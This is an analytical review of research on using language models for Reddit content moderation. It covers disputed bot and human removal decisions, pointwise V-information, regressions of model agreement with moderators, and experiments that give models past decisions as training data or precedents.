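Compared with undisputed human cases, human-only disputes and undisputed cases with a bot were harder at almost every rank, while disputes with a bot were easier at every rank. Alipour and colleagues explain that when a human reverses a bot's decision, the text usually contains clear evidence for the final outcome. This is consistent with the fact that harmless words triggered many removals.

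Measurements by Alipour and colleagues show that disputed cases are not harder to judge in general. Almost all disputes in the log involve a bot, so the typical dispute belongs to the easiest of the four groups. The claim in their abstract, published in May 2026, that disputed cases are "inherently harder to adjudicate than undisputed cases" can therefore only apply to disputes between humans.

Human-only disputes seem to include more comments that look clear but had an unexpected outcome than undisputed human cases do, so ambiguous text alone does not seem to explain why they are hard. The gap in PVI between the two groups is widest near the bottom of the lists, from about the 5th to the 20th percentile. A strongly negative PVI means that RoBERTa-large confidently predicted the opposite of the final action, whereas an ambiguous comment should have a PVI near zero.

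The logarithm exaggerates this part of the gap. Lowering a probability from 0.10 to 0.08 reduces its logarithm by 0.32 bits, while lowering it from 0.90 to 0.88 reduces it by only 0.03. But the gap narrows around the median and widens again above about the 60th percentile, where the logarithm shrinks differences. So human-only disputes also contain fewer comments whose outcome is easy to predict, as we would expect if more of the comments were ambiguous.

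### Dependence on the model

When the base rate is one half, PVI is positive exactly when the model gives the recorded decision a probability above one half, and so predicts it correctly. If a group has low PVI, RoBERTa-large often predicted its decisions wrongly or with little confidence. PVI therefore measures how hard a text is for a seventh model, in addition to the six that the researchers prompted, and not how hard the text is independently of any model.

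PVI has an advantage over macro-F1 because each case has its own score, so it does not automatically fall when a group consists mostly of removals, as the two harder groups probably do. It could still be lower for those groups if RoBERTa-large recognised approvals better than removals. Training on equal numbers of both makes a strong overall leaning towards either unlikely, but the paper does not report PVI separately for approvals and removals, which would show whether the model had such a leaning.

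Xu and colleagues proved that adding models to V can never increase the average uncertainty that remains after reading the text. The uncertainty left by RoBERTa-large is therefore an upper limit for any larger set of models that includes it, and a better model may leave much less. A low V-information value would show that the information isn't in the text only if V contained every possible model, because only then does V-information equal Shannon's information.

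The same examples are often hard for different models, but not always. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the scores that several models of similar design gave to the same examples. The correlations were above 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical. They attribute this difference to CoLA's texts containing less information that the models could use, which makes the scores noisier. Moderation decisions may be more like CoLA in this respect, since all the models predicted them poorly.

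Agreement between models also depends on their size. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, calculated PVI for eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Similar models gave similar scores, but the largest models' scores often differed from those of smaller ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that examples hard for small models may not be hard for large ones.

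Their method does not require fine-tuning. They give the model two prompts, one with worked examples and one with only the answers to those examples, and compare the probability it assigns to the recorded answer under each. Alipour and colleagues ran four open models themselves, including Llama 70B, so they could have used this method to check whether the same comments were hard for a model about 200 times the size of RoBERTa-large.

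### Information outside the comment

PVI also depends on the model's input. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "That was great!", which could come from a restaurant review or a film review and would have a different PVI in each collection. RoBERTa-large had a similar problem with comments from 24 communities, because its input did not include which community each comment came from. The comment about buying during downtime might be normal in a forum for investors and off-topic in one about politics.

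In an earlier study, *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognise nine types of rule violation on Reddit. Putting the community's name in front of the comment clearly improved the results, by 8 points of F1 for incivility. Some of the improvement came from learning which rules a community had. For example, a model given the name could learn that r/classicwow has no harassment rule and that its moderators deal with harassment under a civility rule. Knowing the rules helps a model choose the right type of violation, but it would help less with deciding whether to remove a comment.

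Adding the conversation had mixed results, but it could decide particular cases. In one, a user said they had found a product and linked to it. The comment looked helpful on its own, but Park and colleagues point out that the same user had written the previous message, which asked where to buy the product. Together, the two messages look like an advertisement.

Moderators often leave the queue to look for this kind of information. One moderator surveyed by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan described checking whether the user who posted a possible joke had a history of trolling, including in other communities. Another looked only at the user's behaviour within the community. These two could make opposite decisions about the same comment without disagreeing about its text. But context doesn't always affect the decision. A third moderator read the thread around a violation mainly to find other comments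 to remove.

Some decisions have almost nothing to do with the comment, such as those that apply to a whole thread. Alipour and colleagues do not describe excluding these from the sample they used to calculate PVI. If a moderator removed a whole thread, the harmless comments in it would have a low PVI however well a model understood them. They did try to exclude removals based on the state of a user's account, such as its age, but acknowledge that some may remain.

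The recorded text can also make a case look easier than it is. If the text is only the notice "Removed by Reddit", RoBERTa-large could learn which final action usually goes with that notice, which would give the case a high PVI.

*Conditional probing* (2021) provides a way to measure how much such extra information would help. It defines a version of V-information for what one input adds to another, comparing the uncertainty of a model that has only the first input with that of a model that has both. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this to a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A list of 50 potentially offensive words provided 0.490 bits of usable information about the label, and still added 0.482 bits for a model that already had the post's tone (positive or negative). Researchers could use the same calculation to measure how much the thread or the author's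 history adds to the text of a disputed comment, though Alipour and colleagues did not try this.

### Wrong and divided decisions

A very low PVI is sometimes a sign that the recorded answer is wrong. One of the ten hardest examples that Ethayarajh and colleagues found in SNLI describes a woman laughing, and the recorded answer is that this description implies she is not laughing. The example has a PVI of −7.9, although any reader can see the right answer.

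Final actions in human-only disputes are especially likely to cause this problem, because they may not match what most of the team would have decided. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 0.9 to the majority's decision. If the final action matches the majority in 95 per cent of cases, the model's average PVI is 0.69. If it matches in only 70 per cent, the average falls to −0.10, even though the model predicts the majority's decision equally well. A model trained on such decisions would learn to be less confident, but the researchers did not give RoBERTa-large information about which comments moderators had disputed.

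PVI is also low when the moderators are divided. If 70 per cent of a team would remove a comment and 30 per cent would approve it, even a perfect predictor can only give removal a probability of 0.7. If each recorded decision came from a randomly chosen moderator, the predictor's average PVI on such comments would be 0.12 bits. This difficulty is inherent, because no improvement to the model could remove it while the team remained divided.

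Ethayarajh and colleagues found that PVI tends to be higher when human annotators agree. But in two datasets with five annotators per example, Lu and colleagues measured a correlation of only about 0.3 between PVI and annotator agreement, so differences in agreement account for about a tenth of the variation in PVI. A comment's low PVI is therefore weak evidence that moderators would disagree about it.

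### The case for inherent difficulty

The best support for Alipour and colleagues' view comes from combining PVI with the tests of prompted models. Six models from four families, including one with 70 billion parameters, had their lowest scores on the same two groups that were hard for RoBERTa-large. The researchers gave these models the community's rules but did not train them on any of these decisions. The difficulty is therefore unlikely to come from a weakness peculiar to RoBERTa-large.

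Kachwala and colleagues found that using larger models and including more of the conversation improved results only slightly. This offers some further support, since a larger model that also reads the thread might still do poorly on disputed cases. But *PluRule* does not identify which cases were disputed or include the author's history.

None of the seven models in *The Gray Area* received the thread or the author's history, and the researchers scored them all against the same final actions. Missing information or unreliable final actions would therefore have made every model do worse on the same cases, just as real ambiguity in the text would. The mix of approvals and removals probably also lowered the macro-F1 scores of the six prompted models in both groups.

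Whether improving the models is unpromising, as the published abstract claims, depends on why human-only disputes are hard. If RoBERTa-large is weak, a better model should help. If the decisions depend on a user's history, even an excellent model will fail until it receives that history. If the moderators are divided, neither a better model nor the user's history will help much, and the researchers' proposal to send such cases to several moderators makes more sense. PVI from one small model reading one comment at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

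A stronger test would use a current model to calculate PVI for human-only disputes, first from the comment and the rules, then with the thread and the author's history added. Several moderators would also vote on each case, so that a mistaken final action did not count against the model. If PVI stayed low under those conditions and the votes were close, the cases themselves would be hard to judge.

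## What predicts agreement within disputed cases

To find out what made Llama 70B more likely to match moderators' decisions in disputed cases, Alipour and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical model that relates an outcome to several features at once. They conclude that the norms of the local community matter as much as the difficulty of the text. The estimates for community and text are similar in size, but neither measures exactly what its name suggests.

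### How the regression works

The researchers chose Llama 70B because it scored best of the six models. Each of the 13,271 observations records whether Llama 70B's answer matched one human moderator's action in a disputed case. If a bot removed a comment and a human restored it, the case gives one observation. If one human approved a comment and another removed it, the case gives two, because the researchers compared the same answer with both actions.

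The regression works with log-odds instead of probabilities. If the probability of a match is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of zero. To convert back:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Near 50 per cent, adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points.

For each observation, the regression adds up several contributions:

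log-odds of a match = intercept + text clarity + moderator's experience + action + theme + community

Text clarity is the comment's PVI score from RoBERTa-large. Experience is the time since the moderator joined the team, action is whether the moderator approved or removed the comment, and theme is one of the seven from the topic model. Community is a random intercept, so each community shifts the prediction up or down by its own amount. The regression models these shifts with a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's standard deviation.

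Text clarity and experience don't share a unit with yes-or-no features such as approval, so Alipour and colleagues divided the first two by two standard deviations, as Gelman (2007) recommends in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*. The estimate for text clarity therefore compares a comment one standard deviation below average with one that is one standard deviation above it. An evenly split yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from "no" to "yes" is also a change of two standard deviations.

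### The estimates

The intercept of 0.11 corresponds to a 53 per cent chance of a match for a removal with average text clarity and experience, in an average community, before any adjustment for theme. The table changes one feature at a time from this baseline. The published figure for community, 0.28, is one standard deviation, so the table doubles it to make it comparable with the others.

| Feature | Change | Log-odds (95% interval) | Chance of a match |
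|---|---|---|---|
| Text clarity (PVI) | one standard deviation below average to one above | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.57) | 47% to 59% |
| Community | one standard deviation below average to one above | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.76) | 46% to 60% |
| Moderator's experience | one standard deviation below average to one above | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | 51% to 54% |
| Action | removal to approval | −0.16 (−0.20 to −0.12) | 53% to 49% |

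The claim that local norms matter as much as the text is based on the similar ranges for text clarity and community, but both effects are modest. In a regression of this kind, the share of variation that lies between groups is σ² / (σ² + π²/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the groups' shifts. *Geographic inequalities in HIV testing uptake among young women in sub-Saharan Africa* uses this formula to compare neighbourhoods. With σ at 0.28, differences between communities account for about 2 per cent of the variation in matches. Text clarity also accounts for about 2 per cent by the same calculation, so nearly all the variation comes from something else, including chance.

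Two communities picked at random usually differ by less than the table's 14 points. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* gives a formula for the median odds ratio, which measures the typical difference between two communities. Here it is e^(0.95 × 0.28), or 1.3. If Llama 70B matched half the moderators' decisions in one community, it would typically match about 57 per cent in a second, more predictable one.

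The model was slightly less likely to match moderators' approvals than their removals. Alipour and colleagues describe its agreement as more consistent for removals, but a program that ignored the comments and answered "remove" 52 per cent of the time would produce the same gap. It would match 52 per cent of removals and 48 per cent of approvals, a difference of 0.16 in log-odds.

Llama 70B's chance of a match was highest, at 60 per cent, for comments about the community's own subject (estimate 0.30). It was 58 per cent for politics and current events (0.23), 57 per cent for complaints about moderation (0.16) and 54 per cent for borderline content, such as low-effort jokes and personal attacks (0.05, with an interval that includes zero). Alipour and colleagues suggest that the model used the community's description and rules to judge comments on that community's subject, and they call trolling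 and subtle misbehaviour a "blind spot". But the model did only a little better on the other themes, so its difficulty is hardly specific to borderline content.

The published intervals are probably too narrow. With 24 communities and a standard deviation of 0.28 between them, the interval for the intercept, which is the average community's log-odds, would normally extend about 0.11 in either direction, but it extends less than 0.04. The interval for approvals is also narrower than 13,271 independent yes-or-no observations would allow. Some fast methods of fitting a regression make intervals too narrow because they ignore how uncertainty about one estimate affects the others.

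The observations are not fully independent, because the same moderator can supply hundreds of them. The regression has no term for individual moderators, so the slightly higher agreement with experienced moderators could come from a few very active ones whose decisions happened to be easy to predict. The regression also leaves out whether an action was the final one. Moderators who reverse a colleague tend to be slightly more senior, so the apparent effect of experience may partly reflect having acted last.

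### Pairs of opposite decisions

When one human approves a comment and another removes it, any answer matches exactly one of them. Agreement in such a case is therefore always 50 per cent, whether the answer comes from Llama 70B, a perfect model or a coin toss.

Human-only disputes make up about a quarter of the disputed sample, according to the rough estimate from the sequences in the logs. If each has two human actions and each dispute with a bot has one, human-only disputes supply about 40 per cent of the observations. A model that matched 60 per cent of the human decisions in disputes with bots and half of those in human-only disputes would match only 56 per cent overall.

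The estimate also implies about 15,000 observations, more than the regression contains. The researchers may have dropped the actions of moderators whose joining dates they could not find. Some pairs would then have lost one member, and the remaining action could either match or not, like any other action.

Both observations in a complete pair have the same text clarity, theme and community, and exactly one of them is a match. These three factors can't change the match rate in such pairs, which is always 50 per cent, so their estimated effects must come almost entirely from disputes with bots. If complete pairs make up 40 per cent of the observations, the 12-point effect of text clarity corresponds to about 20 points in the rest. The regression may therefore understate how well text clarity predicts agreement when a human corrects a bot, and it provides almost no evidence about the effect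 of text clarity when two people disagree.

The pairs can also create differences between communities. Suppose two communities have identical norms and differ only in how much they use bots. In one, every dispute is between two humans, while in the other, every dispute is a human correcting a bot, and Llama 70B matches 60 per cent of the corrections. The first community has log-odds of zero and the second 0.41, a gap larger than the published standard deviation.

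### What text clarity measures here

RoBERTa-large was trained on final actions, and PVI measures how confidently it predicted them. In a dispute with a bot, the human's action is usually the final one. The regression therefore relates how well RoBERTa-large predicted a decision to whether another model predicted the same decision. A positive estimate means the two models tend to succeed on the same cases, which could happen because the text is clear or the recorded decision is typical.

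One published example, a comment that was eventually approved after a dispute with a bot, calls someone a murderer and says she will be hanged. Few readers would find it ambiguous, but its PVI is −2.744 because RoBERTa-large gave approval a probability of only 7 per cent. If a moderator restored it along with a whole thread, or the community tolerated such language, Llama 70B would probably fail to match the decision too. In the regression, this would count as evidence that unclear text makes agreement less likely.

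The difficulty of a case could be measured independently by having people other than the moderators whose decisions the model has to match judge it. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether texts that divide one group also divide another. Political texts on which the three authors had disagreed also divided crowd workers more than other texts did. Two randomly drawn crowd judgements of the same text were about ten percentage points more likely to differ if the authors had disagreed on it.

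Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier regression in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, measuring difficulty by how widely annotators' labels were spread. They used 219,359 judgements of offensive language and two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The estimate for difficulty was −1.75 on the same scale of two standard deviations, which corresponds to a fall from about 81 to 42 per cent in the chance that a model gave the same label as an annotator.

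Some of that fall is unavoidable when annotators disagree. The effect would probably be smaller in disputed moderation cases, where moderators have disagreed at least once. But it suggests that collecting several people's judgments of each comment could explain more than PVI does.

### What the community term contains

The random intercept captures anything that makes a match more or less likely throughout a community and that the other features do not account for. Alipour and colleagues interpret it as local norms. Kim and colleagues found that communities do tolerate similar content to different degrees, so norms are a reasonable candidate. But several other differences would have the same effect:

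- Some communities write down what their moderators look for, while others leave it unstated, so the prompts were more informative for some communities than for others.
- Some rules changed during the five years of logs, so the rules in a prompt may not be those that a moderator applied. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, the largest group of communities kept mainly to basic civility rules, while others changed their approach more often.
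- A crude word filter produces obvious mistakes that a model can recognise, whereas a filter that holds back every comment produces routine approvals.
- The sample has equal numbers of final approvals and removals from each community, but the regression also includes decisions that another moderator later reversed. The mix of human actions can therefore still vary, and a model that leans towards removal would match more of them in some communities than in others.

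Even if norms explained all of the spread, the regression could not fully separate their effect from that of the text. RoBERTa-large was not given the community a comment came from, so a decision that depends on the community can get a low PVI. The estimate for text clarity then includes some of the effect of local context. Conversely, if one community's irony is harder for Llama 70B to interpret than for RoBERTa-large, the community term includes that extra difficulty.

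Epidemiologists call a related mistake the "Table 2 fallacy", a term that Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised in 2013. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes it as reading every estimate in one regression as a separate, comparable effect. Each estimate depends on which other features the regression holds constant, and controls that suit one estimate may distort another. Local norms may influence which subjects people discuss and how predictable the decisions are, in which case holding theme and PVI constant would remove part of the norms' effect. The total influence of community could be larger than 0.28, while the part due to norms could be smaller.

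### Experiments that change the context

*The Gray Area* included the community's name, description and rules in every prompt, so its results cannot show whether this information helped Llama 70B. Kim and colleagues compared prompts with and without such information. ChatGPT's scores rose when they named the community but not when they added its rules, though they tested removals in general rather than disputed cases. Mazzoni and Failla ran controlled tests with rules and past decisions on PluRule, which does not mark disputed cases either.

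*GMP* (2026) is a benchmark that varies the moderation rules. One of its rule sets, for comments on a news livestream, forbids hatred based on nationality. Another, for an esports chat, allows it, because anything not listed as a violation is allowed. A model therefore has to follow the rules in the prompt instead of relying on a general idea of what is offensive. The benchmark does not test whether a model can apply unwritten norms.

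Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, varied what readers knew about posts from six Reddit communities and collected 9,587 judgements from 321 people on whether the posts expressed distress. Some readers shared an identity with the community, such as being a parent or a veteran, and knew where the posts came from. The others did not share the identity and saw only the text. The informed insiders matched the insiders' combined judgement 82.3 per cent of the time, against 80.5 per cent for the outsiders.

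Their regression included random intercepts for both the post and the reader to account for difficult posts and unusual readers. Insiders had 1.18 times higher odds of a match than outsiders (95 per cent interval 1.01 to 1.39). Those who had only browsed the community for five to ten minutes did about as well as those who already used it at least occasionally. The advantage was larger, at 1.32, in a random sample of posts that the researchers had not selected for signs of distress. Local context may matter more when the text has fewer obvious cues.

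Aquilina and colleagues also told nine open models which community a post came from and asked them to adopt its perspective. Together with some worked examples, this typically improved macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.08, though the gains were negligible for the larger models. The models exaggerated distress less often but missed it more often. For r/AskMen, the added misses outweighed the benefit.

Context can also help in some communities and hurt in others. *Handle with Care* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) asked models to write comments reacting to news about COVID-19 and compared their tone with real comments from 207 Reddit communities. Naming the community improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's match in 79 communities and worsened it in 85. For the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the numbers were 95 and 75. With only about ten posts per community, many of these changes could be due to chance. If some are real, differences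 in agreement between communities may partly reflect how well a model uses local information, as well as how much moderators' decisions depend on it.

These studies give reason to expect that local context has some effect, but not to estimate its size for disputed cases, because judging distress and imitating comments are different tasks from moderation.

### A design that would separate the explanations

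A better test would give a model the same disputed comments with no community information, with information about the community they came from, and with information about a different one. If local context matters and the model can use it, only information about the right community should improve its agreement with that community's moderators. If agreement were the same in all three conditions, either the context is irrelevant or the model cannot use it.

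Human judgements could help to show whether disagreement over a comment comes from local norms or from the difficulty of the comment itself. Several moderators from the comment's own community would vote on it independently, as would several from another community. Some of the outsiders would see only the comment, and others would also get the rules and a description of the community. If each group were nearly unanimous but the two groups reached opposite decisions, the difference would suggest local norms. If both groups were divided, the comment itself would probably be hard to judge. If the informed outsiders agreed with the local moderators and the uninformed ones did not, the written information would be enough to convey the norm.

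Aquilina and colleagues note that their study could not separate the effects of shared identity and of knowing where a post came from. Doing so would require both insiders and outsiders, with some in each group told the source and others not. In moderation, it would be difficult to keep local moderators uninformed, because they might recognise their own community's comments even without a label.

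The analysis would compare the model's answer with each team's majority and account for how close the vote was. It would treat human-only disputes separately from corrections of bots, and include random intercepts for comments and moderators. The outsiders' votes on the bare text would replace PVI as the measure of difficulty, so the local decision would no longer appear on both sides of the regression.

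With 500 comments and ten votes on each, the study would need 5,000 judgements. Aquilina and colleagues collected nearly twice as many from paid participants, although experienced moderators would be harder to recruit.

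## Experiments that give models a community's past decisions

Alipour and colleagues prompted models with a community's rules but none of its moderators' earlier decisions. If moderators follow local norms that the rules leave out, their past decisions should give models some of that missing information. Researchers have provided these decisions by fine-tuning a model on thousands of them or by putting a few in the prompt as precedents. None of the published experiments appears to score disputed cases separately, so they can only show whether past decisions help with moderation in general.

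### Training a model on removals

Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, fine-tuned three small language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, separately for each of 15 popular Reddit communities. They trained each model on 8,000 of the community's comments from 2016 and 2017, half of which moderators had removed. On other comments from the same communities, the best small model correctly predicted whether moderators had removed a comment 77.9 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which is much larger but was not fine-tuned on these communities, was correct 65.8 per cent of the time. The small models' average accuracy ranged from 60 per cent in r/AskReddit to 91 per cent in r/changemyview.

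The small models did better mainly by removing more comments. GPT-4o caught 45 per cent of the comments that moderators had removed, and the best small model caught 78 per cent. According to the published averages, the small model also wrongly flagged about 22 per cent of the comments that had stayed up, compared with about 14 per cent for GPT-4o. As in other tests on this dataset, moderators had not necessarily reviewed the comments that stayed up.

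A fine-tuned model can improve by learning one community's norms or by learning habits that moderators share across Reddit. To tell these apart, Zhan and colleagues tested each model on communities it had not been trained on. In r/askscience, models trained on r/science and r/history reached 65 per cent, well ahead of the large models. In r/AskReddit, two of the three small models did worse when trained on that community's own removals than when trained on removals from any of ten other communities. These are favourable examples, since models trained on other communities averaged only 58 per cent in r/askscience. But they show that a model can beat GPT-4o without being trained on any decisions from the community it moderates.

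Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, built a system on this idea. They trained seven models, each on one community's removals, and had them vote on comments from 30 other communities. The best version had an F1 of 0.72, against 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven communities together and 0.52 for GPT-4o. None of the seven models had learned from the 30 communities' decisions, so knowledge of those communities' own norms cannot explain the lead over GPT-4o. Results varied by community, and versions built on one of the small models scored from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch.

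GPT-4o's score of 0.52 probably exaggerates how far behind it was. The score seems to measure mainly how well a model detects removals, since one untrained model scored only 0.08 in r/AskHistorians, far too low for an accuracy on evenly split data. Such a measure heavily penalises lenient models. In *SLM-Mod*, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66 per cent, but its precision of 76 per cent and recall of 45 per cent give an F1 of 0.56 for removals.

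Other results suggest that local decisions do help. Kim and colleagues also trained BERT on removals from 60 communities without labeling which community each came from. This pooled model had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for ChatGPT without the community's name and 0.81 for models trained on each community's own removals. Learning what Reddit moderators generally remove may therefore account for more of the improvement over ChatGPT than learning one community's practice. Some of the test communities contributed nothing to the pooled model's training, so the 0.08 gap between the pooled and community-specific models may overstate the value of local data for communities already in the pool.

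Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, found an even smaller local advantage when models predicted which comments a community would vote into its top 5 per cent. The study used 75,000 comments from 15 communities. Its best model had an AUROC of 0.73 when trained on all the communities together and 0.74 when trained on each separately (guessing would give 0.5). Votes come from users rather than moderators, and the pooled model had about 15 times as much training data, so this is only indirect evidence about moderation.

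Samory and colleagues trained models on logs from Lemmy. Their better model compares a comment with each of a community's rules and picks the rule that fits best, or none. It had a macro-F1 of about 0.87 in deciding whether a comment broke any rule, far above the best score of 0.61 in *The Gray Area*. But a basic program that only counts words, trained separately for each community, scored 0.76, so the task was fairly easy.

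One reason for the high score is how the researchers chose the comments. They kept only removals for which moderators gave a reason that could be matched to a rule, and compared them with a random sample of comments that nobody had removed. To keep the labels accurate, they also excluded comments that moderators had removed in bulk or later restored. Restored comments are the kind of case that would count as disputed, so the high score is little evidence of how well the models handle such cases. The models also did worse on communities and rules absent from their training.

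### Criteria that the rules leave out

Past removals can reveal standards that aren't in the written rules. Kim and colleagues trained a version of BERT that could estimate how likely a comment containing a given short phrase was to be removed. They then looked for phrases that scored much higher in one community than in others.

In r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams made up of real players, the phrases "thinking about starting" and "should I use" strongly predicted removal. The community bans individual threads about a user's own team, and people typically use these phrases when asking for advice about theirs. A reader who knew only the rule might not expect these phrases to matter. In r/Games, place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" scored unusually high, which Kim and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement of the rule against off-topic posts. Comments naming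 game companies also scored high, and many of the removed ones criticised the company.

A model trained on past decisions can treat a word as grounds for removal when the word merely tends to appear in removed comments. Kim and colleagues had language models write 50 comments that mentioned "mod" without criticising moderators. Of the 60 community models they tried, 16 marked all 50 for removal. This matched a pattern in the training data, where moderators in 16 per cent of communities had removed more than 90 per cent of the comments containing the word. But removed comments made up half of that data, whereas moderators usually remove about 5 per cent of comments. After adjusting for this difference, a 90 per cent removal rate in the data corresponds to only about a third of such comments in normal traffic, so a model that removed every mention would be much stricter than the moderators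 it learned from.

Some of these criteria also apply only for a time. The word "Russian" strongly predicted removal in r/politics in 2016, when users accused one another of being Russian spies. A model trained on those decisions could keep treating the word as suspicious long after the accusation stopped being common.

### A few random examples

Fine-tuning needs thousands of decisions and has to be repeated when norms change. Adding past decisions to a prompt is simpler, but early results were disappointing. Zhan and colleagues tested this in the five communities where large models had done best, giving the models two or four randomly chosen comments with the moderators' decision on each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini either improved by less than 4 per cent or got worse. Cohere's Command R+ usually improved by more than that but still did not outperform GPT-4o overall.

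The effect of adding examples was also inconsistent. In r/politics, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 62.1 per cent with two examples and 69.8 per cent with four. Four examples improved accuracy by less than 4 per cent compared with none, so two examples must have lowered it by at least three points.

*VASTU* included a similar test with three examples from the same community. GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.60, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini did not improve. Two fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models reached 0.64 and 0.65. Goyal and colleagues conclude that recognising what a community values requires training on that community. However, three examples are a very small sample of a community's preferences, and the test does not rule out that more or better-chosen examples would improve the results.

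Random examples are unlikely to cover the kind of comment the model has to judge. If a community's removals fall evenly into ten kinds, and half of the available examples are removals, four random examples have less than a one-in-five chance of including a removal of the same kind as the new comment. The other examples may show only that the community removes insults, as every community does. Choosing examples that resemble the new comment avoids this problem.

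### Similar cases as precedents

Mazzoni and Failla tested similar precedents in October 2026 with two programs, Jev and the open-source Laya, which they call "System One" models. Like a language model, such a program reads instructions and examples in ordinary English, but it returns an option from a fixed list, a probability or a score instead of text. The name refers to the distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive judgement and slow reasoning.

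One experiment used PluRule, where the correct answer is either the exact rule a comment broke or "no rules broken". For each comment, an embedding model selected the five past cases from the same community that were closest in meaning. The language model being tested received the text of each case and its recorded decision.

Precedents can inflate a program's accuracy if they also shorten the list of possible answers. If the five past cases involve only two rules, and the program may choose only those two or "no rules broken", a guess has a good chance of being right. Jev gave the exact answer 72.5 per cent of the time when its choices were limited in this way. To measure the effect of the precedents themselves, Mazzoni and Failla also compared Jev's results with and without them, using the same list of rules both times.

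These are Jev's results in the six communities with the most cases, including r/changemyview and r/excel. The lower two rows leave out rules for which the community had no past cases in the data.

| Rules on the list | Precedents shown | Exact answer | Exact rule found in violating comments | Compliant comments recognised | Violation or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% | 64.4% |
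| All | five | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| Only those with past cases | none | 59.3% | 46.5% | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| Only those with past cases | five | 67.5% | 65.5% | 69.5% | 72.6% |

With all the rules listed, precedents raised the share of exact answers by 12.4 points (95 per cent interval 11.6 to 13.1). Jev became much better at identifying the broken rule, but no better at recognising compliant comments. In tests like *The Gray Area*, models decide only whether to remove a comment, so the closest comparison is the last column, where the gain was 6.7 points.

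Part of that gain came from learning which rules the moderators cite. Removing the unused rules from the list raised Jev's share of exact answers by 6.6 points without any precedents. With the shorter list, precedents added another 8.2 points to the share of exact answers but only 3.2 points to the score for deciding whether there was a violation. Moderators could explain which rules they enforce in a sentence, without showing any past cases.

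In the main test, precedents could come from any part of PluRule. When Mazzoni and Failla took them only from its training data, the gains in exact answers were similar, at 11 and 13 points on two separate sets of comments. They did not try precedents from a different community, so it is hard to tell how much Jev gained from learning local norms and how much from seeing relevant examples of violations that any community would remove.

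The improvement was smaller on PluRule's full test set, which covers many more communities: precedents raised Jev's exact accuracy from 48.4 to 53.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 reached 57.7 per cent without precedents, although its input also included the surrounding conversation.

Suitable precedents were often missing. The broken rule appeared among the five retrieved cases for only about 42 per cent of violations, a figure calculated by combining the published results for each kind of rule. The share was 9 per cent for rules on relevance and 19 per cent for rules on low effort. Precedents barely changed Jev's scores on these two kinds of rule, so the test can't show whether good precedents would help where local judgement matters most. Jev gained nine points on a large miscellaneous group of rules, where the broken rule appeared among the retrieved cases 63 per cent of the time.

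Past decisions hardly helped Laya. Its exact accuracy fell from 38.1 to 36.7 per cent in the six large communities and rose from 35.8 to 37.1 per cent on the full test set. On a separate collection of tweets, past decisions led it to label far more tweets offensive, and its accuracy fell from 74.5 to 52.9 per cent.

In a test with Facebook's hate-speech policy, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the policy names in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev's exact accuracy was 52.5 per cent with the codes and 50.9 per cent with the names, which suggests that it compared the new sentence with the earlier ones rather than relying on what the names meant. Making such comparisons could help a model apply unwritten norms, which have no name for it to interpret.

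Jev also reports how confident it is in each answer. With precedents and the full list of rules, it was at least 80 per cent confident in 45 per cent of its answers in the six large communities, and 79.5 per cent of those were correct. By subtraction, about 53 per cent of the remaining answers were correct. On the full test set, it was that confident in 41 per cent of its answers, and 67.6 per cent of those were correct. A community could let Jev handle the confident cases and send the rest to moderators, but between a fifth and a third of the automatic answers would be wrong. Some of those errors would involve only the choice of rule.

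Precedents also made Jev less overconfident. In the repeat with separate training data, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 12 points without precedents and by 5 points with them. Laya's confidence was rarely high and poorly predicted which answers were correct.

### Written policy compared with examples

In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues compared written instructions with examples on Bluesky. One set of prompts contained the platform's policy in varying detail. Another contained ten posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled for each type of violation, plus ten safe posts from verified organisations.

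On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples. Bluesky's own service scored 0.22, because it had labelled only about an eighth of the unsafe posts. Only about 25 of the posts were unsafe, so these scores depend on very few cases. The published rates imply that Gemini found the same number of unsafe posts with either prompt and wrongly flagged one more safe post with the examples. GPT-5.6 also did about equally well with both, but several open models did worse with examples.

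Using examples was also slower and more expensive, because each prompt had to include many posts and their images. The open model Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with examples. For GPT-5.6, using examples cost 32 times as much.

Researchers rather than moderators decided the correct answers in this benchmark. The two who first judged each post agreed with a kappa of 0.813, much higher than the 0.46 for moderators of Reddit's science community. However, many of the posts were easy, including 1,000 from verified organisations that the researchers all judged safe.

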